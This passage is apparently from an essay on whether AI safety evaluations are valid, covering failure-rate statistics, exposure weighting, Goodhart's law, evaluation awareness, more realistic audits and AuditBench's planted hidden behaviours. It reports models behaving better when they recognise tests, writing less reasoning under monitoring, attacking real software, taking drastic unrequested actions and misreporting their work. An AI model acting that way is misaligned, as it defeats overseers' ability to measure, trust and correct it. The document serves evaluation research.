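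WildChat did much worse on six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times, which covers eight categories including these six. The two figures were probably averaged differently, with a few enormous errors producing the 37. In any case, about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they give little evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

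The researchers also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each of 10,000 replies contained anything misaligned, rather than score fixed categories. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs.

This is surprising because Petri invents elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists of ordinary and often trivial requests. About 3% of the sampled conversations are nothing but a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations:

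- Ordinary conversations might reveal a general tendency to behave safely, which also determines what a model does in Petri's high-stakes scenarios.
- Petri's overall score might mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or complying too readily, rather than the rare and serious misbehaviour it is meant to find.

It is unclear which explanation is right. If the first is, a test on ordinary chats could substitute for an audit while using far fewer resources. If the second is, a good Petri average would be weak evidence about deception or sabotage. Comparing WildChat with each of Petri's dimensions separately would help to decide between them. The second explanation would be more likely if the agreement came mainly from dimensions such as compliance with misuse and disappeared for those about resisting oversight.

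Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and the comparison does not control for the models' release dates or capabilities, so either might also explain much of the correlation. The judge is an OpenAI model and may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

The agreement is therefore evidence of convergent validity, but it doesn't show that Petri predicts behaviour after release. Sheahan and Carroll checked WildChat against production rates only for OpenAI's models and fixed categories, while the score that agrees with Petri came from a judge with no fixed categories. To test Petri's predictive validity, researchers would need to compare its scores directly with production rates for models from several companies.

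### How many trials a rare behaviour requires

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about 300 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and about 300,000 for one that occurs 1 time in 100,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this calculation to work out what a safety test with no failures can establish.

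AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would answer all 520 without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence of a lower rate. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time. After 520 clean replies, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends publishing this bound instead of just reporting that no failures occurred.

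The same rule limits deployment simulation. OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of about 600,000 would have a 95% chance.

Detecting a change in a failure rate takes many more trials than observing a single failure. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. The required number is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so detecting a fall from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000 would take about 370,000 replies from each model. The retrospective part of OpenAI's study had only about 200,000 conversations per model, which is one reason to expect some small changes to be measured in the wrong direction.

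All these figures assume independent trials. Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to them. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

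Even a huge benchmark can only bound the failure rate on prompts like its own. If a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up half of real use but is missing from the benchmark, it can score perfectly and still fail 50% of the time in production. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This difference is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

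### Weighting failures by exposure

Researchers without production data can still weight a benchmark's failure rates by how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues do this for Claude 3 Haiku, using request frequencies from WildChat. They cover two categories besides self-harm and hate, but their published results for these two do not match their inputs. The last column below gives the failure rate multiplied by the request frequency.

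| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 1,000 | Published exposure per 1,000 | Recomputed exposure per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7.9 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59.3 | 1.2 | 9.0 |

The published figure for violence and extremism cannot be right, because it is higher than the number of such requests. The correction also reverses the order of the two largest categories. The published table gives violence and extremism almost ten times the exposure of sexual content, but exposure calculated from the inputs is about six times as high for sexual content. A developer who used the published table to set priorities would start with the wrong category.

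The paper's general argument still holds after the correction. The failure rate for sexual content is about seven times that for self-harm, but the exposure is about 800 times as high, mostly because requests for sexual content are more common. The estimates therefore depend heavily on WildChat's mix of requests, which may differ from what people ask Claude. Deployment simulation uses the model's replies to real requests, so it does not have to assume that the model refuses them as often as it refuses benchmark prompts.

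Weighting by exposure can also make a metric reflect a company's market share more than its model's behaviour. In Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that roughly 20 times as many teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate can help a health authority decide which company to talk to first, but it gives a parent no reason to prefer either model.

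Exposure also weights all failures in a category equally. To account for severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of relevant requests (1%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of about $31,600, which gives roughly $14,000 a year. With their high estimate for damages, $2.9 million, the result is more than $1 million a year. They present the calculation only as a rough illustration. Of the five factors, only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the uncertainty about damages alone affects the result more than any likely error in that rate.

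### Harms too rare or severe to count

Frequency in ordinary use is a sensible criterion for hateful remarks. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed OpenAI's greater attention to production traffic, reasoning that an occasional hateful reply to a determined user matters little if such replies are rare in practice. But even one case of successful help with a biological weapon could be too many, so developers can't wait for several cases to find out whether their metric works.

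Some failures are also too rare for simulations to catch reliably. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would require 30 million conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If a filter could pick out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, and all the failures were among them, the failure rate in that group would be 1 in 10,000, and replaying 30,000 of its conversations would give the same 95% chance. But if the filter missed the conversations that lead to the failure, the estimate would be far too low, and the data would not reveal the mistake. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had.

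Kaur proposes instead making each trial more informative. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would then be as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean replies in a test meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. These percentages are invented, and testers would need models they already know to be dangerous to estimate the real ones. The attackers' results would also show only whether a model can be made to cause harm, not how often it will.

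The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in real use. It cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with good benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The report came out in February 2026, before OpenAI's study, which narrows the gap for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats.

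The gap remains for rarer harms. According to the report, evidence is lacking on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and limited incident reporting makes it hard to tell whether companies' precautions work. The report also states that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Even a developer that accurately forecast the rate of a rare harm would therefore usually have no agreed limit to compare it with.

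## What happens when metrics become targets or models recognise tests

A metric can be useful for finding faulty code and still be a poor target. Long modules tend to have more defects than short ones, so a team with little time for inspections can sensibly start with the longest. But if a manager asks for shorter code, a programmer could cut the delivery function to seven lines by deleting the comment and the blank line, which wouldn't fix any bug that made it undercharge for express parcels of exactly 10 kg.

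Statisticians distinguish the two uses in their notation. With D for defects and L for lines,

E(D | L = 7)

is the average number of defects in functions that happen to have seven lines, while

E(D | do(L = 7))

is the average after somebody has made functions seven lines long. A study that correlates a metric with faults estimates the first quantity, but a team that sets a target needs the second, which also depends on how people reach the target. Removing a feature that nobody uses removes its defects too. Deleting comments leaves every defect in place and may make the next programmer's mistakes more likely.

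Nilson and colleagues had this in mind when they required that programmers be able to improve code by changing its score on a metric. For example, an experiment could test this for nesting depth by having programmers reduce it in randomly chosen modules, then comparing later faults in those modules with faults in the rest. The defect studies described earlier observed existing code and did not have programmers change it.

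### How staff respond to bug counts

For any proposed metric, Kaner and Bond ask what happens when people change their behaviour to improve the number, and whether a 20% better score will mean that the attribute is 20% better. They borrow two terms from Robert Austin's work on performance measurement. Distortion means that employees have an incentive to spend time making the numbers look good instead of working towards the organisation's goals. Dysfunction is distortion so severe that employees provide less value than they would if nobody measured them.

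Their main example is the bug count. Some companies use it to decide testers' bonuses and promotions because they assume better testers find more bugs. But a tester who spends a week tracing a fault that destroys users' files might report one bug, while a colleague reports fifteen misaligned buttons and is rewarded for it. Counting bugs also discourages testers from coaching each other or researching a bug well enough to help a programmer fix it. Programmers may come to see bug reports as padding and dismiss them. Managers can also manipulate the count, by assigning the buggiest part of the program to a favourite or the most stable part to someone they want to fire.

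Companies also use weekly bug counts to judge whether a program is ready for release, expecting the number of new bugs to peak early and then decline. Testers can produce this curve by first testing features they know are broken and later rerunning tests that the program has passed many times. At one company, staff wrote bugs on Post-it notes and kept them on a cubicle wall until someone fixed the bug or the official count was low enough to add more. Some notes were lost because they fell off at night and the janitor swept them up.

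Kaner and Bond draw on consulting work and other practitioners' reports, so they cannot say how common such behaviour is. Some test managers instead respond to a falling count by trying new techniques and searching less-tested parts of the program, which pushes the count back up. Kaner and Bond expect more distortion when a metric is only weakly related to the attribute it is meant to measure. They also note that several advocates of measurement would keep individual counts private and use them only for coaching.

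### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart's version is more precise because it describes how a relationship between two quantities tends to break down. For example, a team that sets a limit on code length can still measure length accurately, but length may no longer indicate where the defects are.

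A simple model shows two ways this can happen. Let a score be S = A + G, where A is the attribute and G is everything else that raises the score. If A and G vary independently, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_G, the correlation between the score and the attribute is

r = σ_A / √(σ_A² + σ_G²)

With variances of 4 for A and 1 for G, r is 0.89. If the score decides people's bonuses and some of them work much harder on G than others, the variance of G could rise to 12. That would lower r to 0.5 and make the score a poor guide to who is better.

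If everyone instead raises G by the same amount, r stays at 0.89. The ranking does not change, but every score is too high, so if the pass mark is fixed, some people who would have failed now pass. This would not show up in a study that reported only correlations.

### Training a model towards a score

A developer whose model refuses 188 of 200 harmful prompts can train it to refuse the other 12. The model may then score 100% because it has become better at refusing harmful requests, because it has memorised the 12 prompts, or because it now refuses anything worded like the benchmark. New prompts in the same style would expose memorisation, but detecting a reliance on the benchmark's wording would take requests in a different style, preferably from real users. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section that discusses the risk of contamination or "Goodharting".

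Training can also make a model better at recognising tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. According to Longterm Wiki, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The model might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

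If both rates cover the same runs, and the 4.5% includes every run in which the model recognised the test, awareness can explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points, and only if every one of those runs would otherwise have been covert. The second assumption is doubtful because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that the researchers tried to prevent the increase by removing training examples that showed evaluation awareness, but it still went up. He says Anthropic also saw stated awareness increase while training Claude Opus 4.5, and he expects the same at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a test can become less valid even if nobody trains on it.

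The same ambiguity appears in ordinary releases. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including much less sycophancy, but also showed significantly more stated awareness of being evaluated than earlier models. The improvement may be entirely real, but these two results alone cannot show how much of it would persist in actual use.

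### Models that recognise tests

Code does not change when a tool measures it. If a programmer shortens a function to improve its score, the tool still correctly measures the shorter function that customers run. A model, however, may behave differently in a test than in use, so its score can misrepresent how that same model behaves in use.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and misbehaves at a rate r₁ when it does and r₀ when it does not. The tester will measure

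a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be tests (r₁) and 10% of those it takes to be real (r₀). If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is about 1.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of real conversations, almost nine times the measured rate. Adding more test prompts would narrow the confidence interval around 1.1% without bringing the estimate closer to 9.6%.

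The two shares in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about the oversight process, which the researchers call metagaming.

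| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
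| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column is less alarming than it looks. The copy relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The column also shows what the model can detect when asked, which may differ from what it considers while working. On AIME, the model could identify nearly every transcript as a test but rarely reasoned about oversight.

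The replayed conversations match live ones closely in the first column and within a factor of 2.6 in the others. This strongly supports using deployment simulation to estimate ordinary behaviour.

Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in an AISI test. The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often it acted differently. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Tests that depend on reading a model's reasoning could therefore lose some of their evidence too.

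Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on the model's internal activity, that counts a transcript only if awareness of a test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. cheema reports that the share by this measure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model can consider the possibility of a test in nearly every case but act on it in fewer than half. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has published something close to *a*, but readers also need r₁ and r₀.

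There is some experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes an experiment that identified internal activity linked to test awareness in several open-source models, then strengthened or weakened that activity. This significantly changed the models' safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every model's scores.

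Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis of about 32,000 runs with six models, test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than any awareness of being tested that the model expressed. The paper reports a correlation and gives no evidence about the internal cause.

### More realistic audits

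One response is to make tests harder to recognise. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible steps back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while misbehaviour rates mostly stayed similar. Anthropic distinguishes avoidable cues, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, from necessary ones, such as giving the model unusual authority. Removing the necessary cues would change what the scenario tests.

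*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make Petri's audits look more like real use. At every turn, Petri's auditor drafts four possible next steps. A copy of the target model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and after two rounds the copy picks the most realistic version. To measure the result, the researchers showed the target model an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time.

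| Target model | Audit judged more realistic, before | After | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The transcripts suggest that three of the models behaved worse in the realistic audits because the scenarios were different, rather than because the models were less able to recognise a test. In the ordinary audits, the auditor stated the harmful purpose and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and Sonnet often went along with it, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done, partly because the realistic audits involved longer tasks with more to report.

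GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The realistic audits never combined all three, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Each set of scores may be accurate for its own scenarios, but the scenarios changed along with the realism, so the difference between the scores is not a valid estimate of the effect of evaluation awareness.

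Goodhart's law may also apply to the realism measure. Copies of the target model both chose the steps and judged the finished transcripts, so the auditor may have partly learned what that model considers realistic. Even so, every result is far below 50%. A second technique, running the audits inside real coding software, raised the figure on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

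The researchers also used a similar amount of computation to run longer audits, with up to 235 auditor turns instead of 30. The worst branch of each longer audit showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but was less realistic. Someone looking for faults might reasonably prefer the longer audits, but realism matters more for estimating how the model behaves in use.

### What recognition does to the evidence

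A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

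They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because it might have behaved well only for that reason. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this case, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

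### When validation expires

A metric validated on one generation of models may fail on the next, even if the prompts and the judge stay the same. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves 1% of the time in tests it recognises and 10% of the time otherwise. At those rates, an older model that recognises 30% of tests would score 7.3%, and a newer one that recognises 90% would score 1.9%. The newer model would seem almost four times as safe, although neither rate had changed.

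Recognition seems to increase as models improve. Anthropic's figures rose from 32% to 43% between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, and Longterm Wiki describes a study of 15 open-weight models in which awareness grew steadily with model size. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, named recognition as the main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them.

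Some results last longer. In Desai and colleagues' data, safety benchmarks agreed less with one another than capability benchmarks did, both for models from before October 2024 and for those from after it. Researchers therefore have some reason to trust older findings about how benchmarks relate to one another. But the gap was wider for the newer models, and because the lasting finding was mostly unfavourable to the safety benchmarks, it gives little assurance that a favourable one would last. Correlations between benchmarks could also stay the same if recognising tests raised every model's score by a similar amount, as they did when everyone raised G equally.

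Under the IEEE standard for software metrics, teams should revalidate a metric before using it in a new environment. For safety metrics, a new model generation should count as a new environment. A developer could start with the metrics that influence release decisions, compare the old model's scores with how often the measured behaviour occurs in production, and test how much recognising a test changes the behaviour of both the old and new models. If it has little effect on either, the earlier validation is more likely to apply to the new model.

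## Whether evaluation suites should report only validated metrics

When a developer releases a new model, nobody has yet compared its test scores with its behaviour in use. If each model generation counts as a new environment, a suite that reported only metrics validated for that model would have nothing to report. If the suite also accepted evidence from the previous generation, it could report some metrics, but it would still exclude most of what system cards contain. A developer could drop the unvalidated metrics, label them, limit the claims that rest on them, or use them only to find problems.

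### Excluding unvalidated metrics

Under the IEEE standard, software teams should assess products only with validated metrics. An AI developer who followed this rule would leave a metric out of the system card until someone had validated it, but could still compute it internally as a candidate.

The best argument for excluding unvalidated metrics is that people use whatever numbers they see. Readers will compare a published score with last year's and with a competitor's, even if a footnote warns against it. A suite with dozens of metrics will also show some changes that are due to chance. Exclusion would reduce both problems and give developers a reason to pay for validation, since they could not advertise a score without it.

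The main objection to reporting only validated metrics is that they would give a distorted picture of the risks. Researchers can validate a metric against real outcomes only if those outcomes are common enough to count, so the rule favours metrics of frequent and mostly mild misbehaviour. OpenAI has measured how often its models invent facts in production, but no developer has a comparable record for sabotage. A system card could look reassuring because it left out the worst risks. Developers could also use the rule to hide bad results, such as a rise in deception scores, by truthfully saying that nobody had validated the metric.

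### Labelling every metric

A suite could instead publish all its metrics and state the evidence next to each one. The label for BBQ accuracy might read: "Intended to measure social bias. In a study of 53 models, its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. It is not suitable for comparing models on bias." This takes little effort and gives outside researchers the scores they need to validate the metric later.

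A label has to identify what the number counts, which published results often leave unclear. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users see individual replies, and the model had answered each prompt five times. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five replies was harmful, the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

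A number is easier to remember and repeat than the warning label beside it. Labels also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* points out that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, while benchmarks have no established norms for revision or retirement. A label should therefore name the models in the validation study and give its date. Ideally, someone other than the developer would write it.

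### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim an evaluator wants to make. The evaluator states the claim, decides whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, and looks for the kinds of validity evidence that matter most for it. The same test can therefore be good enough for one claim and useless for another.

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in one of 500 test conversations. To show the model can do this, the tester needs an expert to check the instructions and should try to reproduce the result. The prompts don't have to resemble real use. To claim a rival model does it less often, the tester has to run both models under comparable conditions, with thousands of prompts if failures are rare. To claim a model is safe to release, the tester needs good reason to think the test would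 have exposed a dangerous model.

Kaur calculated how much a test result can change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a certain failure rate or half that rate, and then runs 520 independent prompts. The table gives the probability of the higher rate after the test.

| Rates considered | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
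| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |

In the first row, even one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. In the second row, neither result changes the tester's view much. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails, but it can be very strong evidence that the model is capable of failing. If the procedure would always report a reproducible failure for a model capable of it, and would do so only 2% of the time for a model that isn't, such a report multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 50.

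The evidence required for a release also depends on the cost of a mistake. Kaur calculates how far a clean result must lower the odds that a model is unsafe:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

Here *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one, and *O* is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds are even, τ is 0.01, so the test must reduce the odds by a factor of 100. This takes about 915 clean prompts if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and about 92,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to choose *L*, and a company that loses customers by waiting may choose a lower value than the public would.

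*Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for safety scores. A lower minimum for exploratory work is sensible, but many studies would be too small to distinguish 0.67 from 0.70.

The main objection to this approach is that developers tend to claim more than their evidence supports. A developer may find three failures in a new model and five in the old one, then announce that the new model is safer, although the results show only that the failures exist. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria before testing, and that independent evaluators check whether a test's design supports the claim. Without these checks, a developer can choose the claim after seeing the results.

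### Keeping rough metrics as search tools

A metric that is useless for ranking models can still save researchers a lot of reading. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a serious problem, and a rough metric flags 100 transcripts, including eight of the ten. Its precision is only 8%, but a researcher who reads the flagged transcripts will find eight problems. Reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts would turn up any problems less than half the time.

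A narrow set of validated metrics would also miss new kinds of failure, because nobody can validate a metric for a problem they haven't thought of. Yu and colleagues describe the two benchmarks in their review that looked for unanticipated risks. One used a language model to write new evaluations, and the other had several models interact. Such methods have revealed problems such as herding, in which models copy one another, and behaviour that gets worse as models get larger. Anthropic says Petri has been most valuable when researchers both tracked the scores and read the transcripts carefully.

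However, scores meant for finding problems often end up in headlines, as the behavioural audit's scores did when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the confirmed failures and the number of transcripts searched, and leaving the averages to an appendix. It would also need to say how reliably the search finds problems, because an empty result means little if the tool usually misses them.

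### Why the software rule is hard to apply

Developers may replace a model before a validation study is finished. This is less of a problem for common behaviours. OpenAI looked at the outcomes for GPT-5.4 less than seven weeks after registering its first forecasts. For slower studies, researchers can validate a procedure over several generations of models. If a forecasting method worked for the last four models and has stayed much the same, a developer has some reason to trust it for the fifth.

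Published validations can also be biased. If 20 teams test a worthless metric, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets such a result. If only successful teams publish, the metric will appear to have unanimous support. Developers also have a financial interest in validating their own tests. Registering hypotheses helps with both problems. Because OpenAI registered its hypotheses, readers can see that deployment simulation did not significantly beat the previous model's rates overall.

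Contradictory results are a poor reason to exclude a metric. Coupling predicts faults in some software systems and not in others, and a team can use that information if its own system resembles one that was studied. Evaluators should therefore report conflicting results with each study's conditions, and give more weight to larger and better-designed studies.

The lack of a criterion for catastrophes is a more serious problem, and very large benchmarks would not solve it. Kaur considers two possible rates of harm, one half as high as the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on up to 100,000 prompts reduces its odds against the lower rate by less than half. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean results cannot establish safety and describe the other evidence they rely on. Tests on models with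 known faults might provide such evidence.

### Planted faults

Software engineers have long tested their tests in this way. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, called mutants, and checks whether each one makes any existing test fail. Suppose a programmer has three tests for the delivery function: an express parcel of 12 kg costs €20, a standard parcel of 3 kg costs €5, and a parcel of 0 kg costs nothing. Together, these tests run every line of the function.

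| Change to the function | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|
| `20` becomes `21` | Yes |
| `weight <= 0` becomes `weight < 0` | Yes |
| `and` becomes `or` | No |
| `weight > 10` becomes `weight >= 10` | No |

The tests cover 100% of the lines but catch only half of the mutants. The programmer could catch the third mutant by adding a test for a standard 12 kg parcel, which should cost €5.

If express parcels of exactly 10 kg should have cost €20 all along, the last mutant corrects the program. A programmer who copied the function's current answer, €5, into a new test would catch the mutant, but the test would enforce the wrong price. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect particular changes, so it can't establish whether the original program is right or whether the mutants resemble real mistakes.

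The equivalent for AI is to train a model to have a known flaw and see whether an audit finds it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its auditing agents could reliably flag concerning behaviour in many settings, but the early studies had only a handful of flawed models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train all the models not to confess.

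The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a judge model decided that any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times and compared 13 set-ups, including these:

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
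| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many raw-text completions | 58.0% |

In the last two set-ups, a helper model wrote many different openings, which the target continued either as its own reply or as plain text outside a chat. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor could fail to use helpful evidence a tool produced, so how well a tool performs on its own is a poor guide to its value in an audit.

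Petri's result is less bad than it looks, because the researchers used an early version with its standard scenarios, many of which concern serious sabotage rather than the planted behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. A single success rate would hide this difference, as a composite safety score can.

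These success rates help to interpret an audit that finds nothing. The best tool's success rate was 86.6% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on example conversations, the overall figures imply an average of only about 31%. If a model has an even chance of having a hidden flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm, finding nothing would reduce the probability of a flaw to 12% at the higher success rate, but only to 41% at the lower one. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is more like one that arises naturally, so a developer can't determine from the test which figure to use.

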